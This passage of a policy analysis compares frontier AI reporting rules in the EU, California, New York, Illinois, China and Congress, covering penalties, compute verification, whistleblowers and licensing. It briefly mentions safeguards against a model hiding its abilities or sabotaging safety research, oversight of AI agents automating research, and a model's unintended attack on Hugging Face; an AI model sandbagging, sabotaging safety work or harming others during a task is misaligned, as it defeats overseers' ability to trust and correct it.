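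ARI would require companies to include conditions for stopping in their safety frameworks, as the yardstick does. It usefully adds that when officials and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the company should by default halt further development or release until they resolve the dispute.

### Using the reports to write better law

Over several years, the AI Office could compare each model's notified compute with the abilities described in its Model Report. If models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP rarely showed dangerous abilities but some distilled models below 10^25 did, the Commission would have good reason to raise the threshold and add another criterion. No other regime would produce that evidence, because California and New York do not collect the compute figures and China mostly evaluates the content of models' outputs.

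Other governments would benefit from the comparison, but the individual reports are confidential. The Commission could publish combined results if there were enough companies to hide each one's figures. American restrictions might also limit sharing between governments. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the unpublished federal framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the company in this example might have to choose between complying with the framework and meeting a European demand for access.

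### Disclosing AI's role in building new models

The eight items leave out how much of the work AI systems do. That omission mattered less when people wrote the code and designed the experiments. In October 2026, ARI proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's August blueprint describes such a system in detail.

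The blueprint would cover developers that have begun a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It borrows its schedule from the reports that public companies file for investors:

- Every quarter: a confidential report on how far the company has automated its AI research.
- Within four business days of discovering a material change: a report on the change and any safeguards it triggered.

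Companies would have to report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI output that a person reviews. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to the training code each day and staff reviewed 200 of them, the review rate would be 2%. Companies would also have to show that reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work and can intervene before it goes into use.

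Suppose the company in the invented case lets the new model design the training data for its successor on Monday 26 July. Under the blueprint, the government would hear about it by Friday. California and New York might hear about it on 30 September, if the company's summary mentioned it.

The compute share could still mislead officials, because a model that chooses which experiments to run may use very little computing power but have far more influence than thousands of agents fixing routine bugs. ARI's test of human oversight would partly make up for this, and so would its proposed team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Tests can show that a model has reached a dangerous level while the company did nothing, and if the company never ran them, examiners can find that out.

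Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes more openness about related subjects, including companies' progress towards automating research, how they manage the risks, and any incidents. Publishing this information would let independent researchers check it, but would also give companies a stronger reason to keep it vague. ARI would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and keep the rest confidential.

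The blueprint does not include a separate notice at the start of a training run. It would require each company's framework to specify when the company notifies federal authorities, so the regulator could use its minimum standards to require notice when a run starts. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommended selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the model, the surrounding software and the computing power it uses. A developer-based rule would also be harder to avoid by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

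### Checking the reported compute

In this hypothetical case, the Commission would have to take the figure of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP largely on trust, because the company would supply the inputs for either method of calculating it.

Electricity use provides a rough independent check on the company's figure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. If the site's meter showed a tenth of that during the supposed run, the figure would be wrong. A high reading would prove much less, because chips also use power when running models for customers.

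An inspector could check more with records from the cluster. The company could save copies of the model's weights throughout the run, and the inspector could pick two copies made an hour apart and repeat the training between them. One hour of this run takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so an inspector with 1,000 chips would need about 100 hours to repeat it. The result should be almost the same weights as the later copy, though small rounding differences between machines would prevent an exact match. The inspector would need the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, and would probably have to work at its site.

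Even a perfect match would prove only that the reported training took place. The company could still train a second, unreported model on the same cluster. The reported run occupies the chips for 145 days, and in the other 220 days of the year they could perform another 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a larger run. To rule that out, officials would need a record of what every chip did all year, including those rented from other companies.

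*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a set of proposals from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the federal AI testing centre help lead a consortium to speed up work on verification technology. It also recommends giving the centre at least $84 million a year, about a quarter of what the invented run would cost at Heim and Koessler's price.

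## Penalties for false, late or missing notifications

The European Commission could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million for giving it a false compute figure. In California, the same developer could be fined at most $1 million for a false safety statement. The 2023 US order relied on laws that carry small fines but also possible prison terms for the people responsible.

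| Regime | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | State of mind | Silence, lateness and falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors | Wilful | Covers refusal to answer; accidental lateness is no crime |
| US false-statements law | Five years in prison; for a company, $500,000 or twice the gain or loss | Federal prosecutors | Knowing and wilful | Covers lies and deliberate concealment |
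| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Same maximum for all three |
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None stated | Same maximum; good-faith exception for false statements |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General | None stated | As in California |
| New York, disclosure statement | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | DFS | None stated | Covers missing statements and uncorrected false ones |
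| Illinois | The same amounts as New York | Attorney General; state emergency agency for the daily fine | None stated | As in New York, plus a missing audit |
| China, algorithm filing | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and suspension of updates | CAC and its local offices | Deceit, for false filings | Missing filing: usually a warning first; false filing: cancellation |
| US select agent rules | $500,000 for an organisation, before inflation; prison for some offences | Health and agriculture departments; prosecutors | None for civil fines | Same civil maximum for all three |

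The state fines apply only to large frontier developers. In China, losing the right to operate a service matters far more than the fine.

Trump revoked the 2023 order, but the US false-statements law still covers material lies to a federal agency, whether or not the agency had the power to demand an answer. A developer could probably ignore the October 2026 demand for incident reports without breaking the law, but an employee who answered with a deliberate lie could face a felony charge. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge, so they could charge someone until early 2029 for a lie told in the January 2024 survey.

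### What counts as one violation

SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but does not define a violation, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. If a large developer sent none of its four quarterly summaries for a year, California's Attorney General could count four violations and ask for $4 million. Under New York's RAISE Act, the total could be $10 million, with $1 million for the first summary and $3 million for each of the others. The company might argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already found an earlier one, which would reduce the total to $4 million, and the Act does not settle the question.

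If a company repeats one false claim in its framework, a transparency report and a summary, a court could find one violation or three. Each day of delay probably does not count as a separate violation, because New York's lawmakers set a daily fine for disclosure statements but left it out of the general penalty. A summary one day late and one a year late would therefore carry the same maximum penalty, although the court must consider how serious the violation was.

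California and New York penalise false statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework. A false start date for a training run might not fall under any of these.

The EU caps the fine and lets the Commission consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when setting it. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same maximum for breaking a duty, ignoring a request for information and answering one falsely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Those figures match a different article of the Act, which covers misleading answers to national authorities.

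The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The Commission has five years to act, starting when the breach ends if it is a continuing one, so a developer that never sends a required notification probably cannot just wait for the time to run out.

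### Honest mistakes

In the three states, a false statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a software fault in a company's tests leads it to report that a model poses little risk. The exception would probably apply if careful engineers could have missed the fault. If the company had skipped its usual checks, the statement might be honest but not reasonable, and the exception would not apply.

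The exception covers only statements, so a company that forgets to report an incident is still liable, as is one that accidentally breaks its own framework. The EU penalizes missing and late notifications, as well as false ones, only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it protects careful companies more broadly.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

The Commission described its August 2026 questions about safety as a "simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false answer to a simple request, but not for declining to answer. It has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply.

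The AI Act allows fines for silence as well as for false answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that every request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but need not warn about fines for silence. However, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that refusing a request is enough for a fine. A developer that ignored the August letter would probably have received a formal demand before any fine, but it would have been relying on the Commission's restraint because the Act does not give it a right to stay silent.

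### Defective disclosure statements in New York

New York has a separate fine for defective disclosure statements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets DFS charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a statement or to correct false information in it. This fine is "in addition to any other penalty", so the Attorney General could also argue that the company failed to transmit a "compliant document" and ask for up to $1 million more. A first-time offender that stayed unregistered for a year might therefore owe $1.365 million plus its unpaid fees.

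The act is less clear about a statement that is accurate but incomplete, such as one that omits an owner with a 6% stake. DFS would have to argue either that the omission made the statement false or that the company had not filed the statement the act requires.

Illinois copied both kinds of fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the Senate's version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly.

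### What the fines mean to a company with $20 billion in revenue

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The last column of the table assumes that officials discover and punish one violation in ten and always impose the maximum penalty.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it | Average cost at a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
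| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days | $60 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes | $300,000 |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $100,000 |

The company would compare these costs with what it gains from the violation. Suppose a new model adds 10% to its revenue, and half of the extra revenue is profit. Each day on the market then brings in about $2.7 million in profit. If the company falsely states that it has finished its promised safety tests and releases the model a week early, it gains about $19 million.

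California's fine would not deter this company even if detection were certain, because the Attorney General would have to prove 20 separate violations to take away the profit. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above about 3%, or above 32% if the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum.

The calculation is different for a simple notification, because skipping it doesn't speed up a release. BIS estimated that its reports would take each company about 333 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that costs about $67,000, less than the $100,000 average cost of one violation in California. A small fine can therefore be enough to make a company file routine paperwork, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the company has something valuable to hide, such as a test result that would delay a release.

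Some proposed fines are higher. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a federal bill with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. At that minimum, the company in this example would still gain about $1.7 million a day after paying the fine.

An EU block on a release would cost a company more than any of the American fines. If the EU accounted for a quarter of the model's profit, a month's delay would cost about $21 million. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A late form alone would not meet that test, but a false report that hid a dangerous ability might.

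### The enforcement record

No government appears to have fined an AI developer over a notification about a frontier model by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have, because their laws take effect in January. The EU made its first regulatory move under the Act in August, when it sent requests for information, and the Commission was still assessing some of the answers in December, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The pathogen program has a longer record of penalties. For example, Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report infections and committing other violations.

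California's law faced its first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level against dangers such as a model hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

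OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and expert judgement had found no such autonomy in the model, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

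If the Attorney General accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement about its compliance, the company could invoke the good-faith exception by arguing that it had read its framework honestly and reasonably. The exception would not apply to an accusation that OpenAI broke the framework, and a court would have to decide what the framework required. One release might count as two violations, with a maximum total penalty of $2 million.

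The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no lawsuit or fine over the release appears to have followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened an investigation into a separate matter, the Hugging Face breach.

### Heavier fines and safe harbours

Lawmakers in both California and New York considered much higher fines. Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York originally set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $10 million would have been less than the $19 million gain in the example. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, adjusts to the size of the company and would be a stronger deterrent.

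Heavier fines also have drawbacks. California, New York and Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. Higher maximum fines would strengthen this incentive unless the law also set minimum standards for frameworks. They would also give companies more reason not to report violations they discover themselves.

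A safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes the penalty for those who come forward, could offset this. Suppose a developer discovers that it gave the Commission a false compute figure, and faces a $600 million fine if caught. Counting only the fine, a 10% chance of detection means silence costs it $60 million on average, so confessing would save money only if the reduced fine were below that, a discount of more than 90%. If the chance of detection were 40%, a discount of just over 60% would be enough.

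None of the AI laws described here promises a lower penalty to a company that confesses early. Courts in the three states must consider severity, and the Commission must consider proportionality, so both could still be lenient to such a company. The December 2026 White House memo encourages agencies to reduce liability for reporting cyber threats, but that would not help a company that had reported a false compute figure.

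A law could reduce fines only for late or mistaken filings that the company corrects before officials ask about them, and keep the full fine for deliberate lies. Otherwise a company might lie to gain time for a release, then confess and pay a smaller fine. Victims should still be able to claim compensation for any harm, even if the fine is reduced.

### Whistleblowers and the chance of detection

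Officials have few other ways to discover a missing report about a model that only the company's staff have seen. Suppose 50 employees know about the missing report, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

If only five employees know about a violation, the chance of a leak is about 5%. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore deter violations as much as raising the fine. It also makes a safe harbour more attractive, because a company that expects a leak has more reason to report first.

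SB 53 protects risk staff who report violations of its requirements, including a missing or false filing, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and don't have to show that the violation endangers anybody.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give the employee monthly updates, and inform directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. An internal complaint gives the company a chance to correct a filing, but it does not by itself alert the state.

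An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The law firm Goodwin explains that the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can also temporarily stop the retaliation and award legal fees.

Illinois also prohibits retaliation, but its penalty clause does not list retaliation among the violations the Attorney General can fine. According to Wilson Sonsini, the act expressly rules out private lawsuits, so an employee would probably have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law. New York removed its special protection against retaliation.

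The EU has a whistleblower tool, as well as a complaints channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites those companies to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles don't include the duty to notify the Commission of a large training run, which is in Article 52, and the companies would rarely know about an unreported run.

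None of the three state laws provides payments for informants. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Even 30% of California's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. The same share of a $600 million EU fine would be $180 million.

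## Whether notification leads to licensing or replaces it

In California and New York, a developer can file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, provided it keeps its own written promises. Some supporters of reporting expect it to lead to required approval before release, while others want it to remain the main form of regulation. Some opponents fear that it will lead to licensing.

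### Reporting as a first step

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to SB 53 calls the law "a critical first step". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late rules may leave the public exposed. They think reporting avoids this dilemma because companies choose their own safety methods, disclose the evidence behind them, and let public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out this approach, known as "trust but verify".

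The Carnegie guide predicts that many governments will want assurance that a model has passed suitable tests before they allow its release, though it does not call for licensing. It also identifies AI systems that fully automate AI research as a danger that California still has to address. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for later policy.

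So far California has trusted developers' reports more than it has verified them, because Cal OES can't test models. Governments may also struggle to keep the experts they train. One person who co-wrote the guide joined Cal OES, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the California Report, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, went to OpenAI.

Other groups want binding rules now. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. In *Check Before Launch*, published by the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory vetting to decide whether a model is safe to release. He points out that the United States already regulates many products before they reach the public.

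### Reporting as a substitute

AEI defends mandatory transparency on the grounds that technology outpaces detailed rules and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. It calls transparency a "starting point", so its argument supports keeping reporting but doesn't rule out stricter rules. Reason Foundation, which defends SB 53's narrow scope, comes closer to treating reporting as sufficient.

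Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, would rely on competing independent verifiers. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", he said in reactions published by Capitol Releases.

Rules about frontier AI become outdated quickly, whether they require licensing or only reporting. The EU's compute threshold for reporting, for example, has become outdated. A licensing law could last longer if it set a general test, such as that a model must not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The risk of rules becoming outdated is therefore an argument against writing fixed numbers and methods into law, whether or not the law requires approval.

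Reporting can also satisfy the demand for action without giving officials much power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing around the time of the first AI safety summit in 2023. By June 2026, the company was proposing the compulsory evaluation described earlier, which the Institute for Security and Technology found could not block a release.

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill of its own, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. He also feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. Both companies would benefit from rules that left release decisions to them, but that doesn't make the case for flexible rules wrong.

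### Reporting as an unwelcome start

Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made this objection most clearly when she complained about a "permission based" process. Biden's order required no permission, but her worry about where it might lead was reasonable. Officials can use a register to identify whom to regulate, and lawmakers can later attach conditions to registration. New York already forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement. Lawmakers could turn that requirement into a licence by letting DFS reject a statement on safety grounds.

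A related objection is that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of this view want to leave developers free to experiment without "burdensome licensing regimes". In the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI's domestic uses. He is more sceptical about regulating development at the global frontier, where he thinks structural constraints weaken the usual tools. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute favours "light-touch" legislation.

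### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. It prohibited them from using the model commercially or releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also required them to hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

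SB 1047 let developers judge the risk themselves and required no approval, so it wasn't a licensing law. But the Attorney General could sue, and the fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute. For the $350 million run in the earlier example, that would be $35 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics also complained that the bill's threshold could not incorporate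 other measures as technology changed.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which became the California Report, and a year later he signed SB 53. The new law kept incident reports and written safety plans but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. This is good evidence that reporting can replace stricter regulation, at least for a while.

Since then, California has begun to move back toward stricter rules. The governor's November 2026 recommendations included minimum safety standards and emergency shutdowns. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 7 December 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

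There is little sign that SB 53's filings caused that reversal, so it lends little support to the first-step argument. The Hugging Face breach and other accidents probably did more to change politicians' minds, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

### What other cases show

| Case | Beginning | What happened next | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen rules | Registration for transfers (1996 law) | Approval needed to hold an agent (2002 law) | Anthrax letters |
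| Chinese AI filings | Filing after launch (2022) | Approval before launch, in practice (2023) | Public chatbots |
| US executive order | One survey of developers (2024) | Revoked with no final rule (2025) | New president |
| California | Stricter bill vetoed (2024) | Reporting law (2025), then stricter proposals (2026) | Veto, then accidents |

The pathogen laws support the idea that reporting comes first, but Congress tightened them after a deadly attack exposed how much the shipment records left out, not because officials had studied those records. If AI follows the same course, the timing of licensing may depend more on a disaster than on what officials learn from notifications.

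China's case better fits the argument that notification is a first step toward licensing, because officials expanded the questions they asked and began testing models themselves. But those officials already had wide power over online services and strong political reasons to inspect chatbots. An American agency would have to get comparable power from Congress.

The 2023 order lasted less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether it would lead to licensing, as its opponents feared, or build expertise, as its supporters hoped. Its end shows mainly that one president can undo another's reporting system when Congress has not written it into law. Federal interest in the information outlasted the order, as the 2026 demand for incident reports showed.

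Reporting became approval in two of these four cases. Even if the four were a random sample, someone with no prior view of how often this happens could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 15% and 85%. They are not a random sample, because people tend to cite the reporting rules that changed dramatically. California has required companies to notify people of data breaches since 2003, and every other state has followed, but none requires a licence to keep a customer database.

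### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that offer a more direct test of whether notification leads to licensing or replaces it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
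|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | No approval or binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

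The invented run from the previous sections shows how differently the bills would treat the same information. In that run, tests in April 2027 show that the model can find serious software flaws, staff start using it in July, and the public gets access on 23 September.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to "trust but verify". It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), that draft required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. The July version, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, so companies could have reused much of their state paperwork.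 The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* explains that the bill covered developers according to their spending on AI research. It would therefore cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which is exempt from California's heavier duties because that state's test is based on revenue.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In the hypothetical case, an independent verifier could examine the April test results and the company's safeguards. The company would release the model on 23 September unless the government found it dangerous enough to block.

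Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill would make the test results that companies now publish at release part of an application. The company would have to submit them well before 23 September and wait for an answer. An approval rule for release would not by itself stop staff from using the model from July.

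Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the June order's 30-day review is voluntary, so making approval compulsory would be a large legal change even if companies already feel they have little choice.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their plan in November, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then released a discussion draft. Under the draft, evaluators inside the company could learn of the software flaws in April rather than from a document in September. They would test the model before staff began using it in July and again before its release. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or organisations, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

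The draft would let the federal AI testing centre require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development. To enforce a limit on computation, an obvious input, officials would need to know the planned total before training and keep a running count once it began. Notification would then be part of enforcing the limit, so mistakes in a compute estimate would matter much more than they do in the EU today.

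Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about 11 times as much compute by the time the full system began.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described Senate talks on letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft included a power to block unsafe models. Developers would therefore have to justify their safeguards as well as describe them.

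Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have also pressed for safeguards, although the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not include a Schatz–Warner bill. Schatz argues that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026). Warner argues that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the AI race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

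### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally been more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The date and size of a training run should fit that description fairly well, but a company's opinion about whether its model could cause a catastrophe may not.

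Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the constitutional risk of requiring companies to write reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not force online businesses to assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those reports would have gone to officials on request and stayed confidential, so confidentiality does not settle whether a reporting requirement is constitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court reached a similar conclusion about reports on how social networks define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

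California could answer that SB 53 concerns physical harm and property damage, not the moderation of lawful speech. The law also requires companies to summarise assessments they have made under their own plans. Still, a developer would have a better argument against a compulsory risk assessment than against a notice stating its planned FLOP, which is the weakest form of notification and probably the easiest to defend in court.

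Licensing raises a different problem, because if a model's code or weights count as speech, a developer could call an approval requirement a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on publishing without official permission. In 1999, judges of the same appeals court accepted this argument against export licences for encryption source code in *Bernstein v. United States*. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. A government could also argue that it was regulating what a model does rather than any ideas its code expresses. The prior-restraint argument would be stronger for a developer that wanted to publish its weights than for one selling access to a commercial service.

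### State power over interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade too heavily. SB 53 applies the same duties to companies inside and outside California, so a challenger would have to show that its burden on interstate trade was clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

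In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The decision makes it harder to challenge a state AI law just because it affects a data centre in Texas. Producing a few documents is also a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

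A state licence would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If California could delay a 145-day run in Texas until officials approved it, the delay would affect customers across the country. Two states might also impose conflicting conditions on the same run. California could reduce the risk by licensing only releases to Californians, but most developers launch one model nationwide. A licensing system for training would therefore be easier to defend in court if Congress created it.

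### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can also override, or "pre-empt", state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI rule, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. The Senate removed it from the final budget bill, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to a must-pass bill also failed.

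President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to report information. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, and an agency can override one only with authority from Congress.

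| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year override of laws specifically regulating model development |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Override of state AI laws |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Stronger state laws remain |

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the June clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its broad pre-emption makes it harmful overall. ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, would accept pre-emption only if it were narrow and came with strong federal rules. Londono (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must replace the states' "patchwork", which he considers costly and confusing.

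Federal pre-emption of state laws could decide whether reporting remains a substitute for stronger rules. A federal law that required only reports and overrode the states would block California's proposed safety standards and Illinois's audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center raises the possibility that, if Congress leaves stronger state laws in place, companies may adopt the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

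The Congress that received the December proposals ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control Congress, but Londono expects any law to need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, and only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor.
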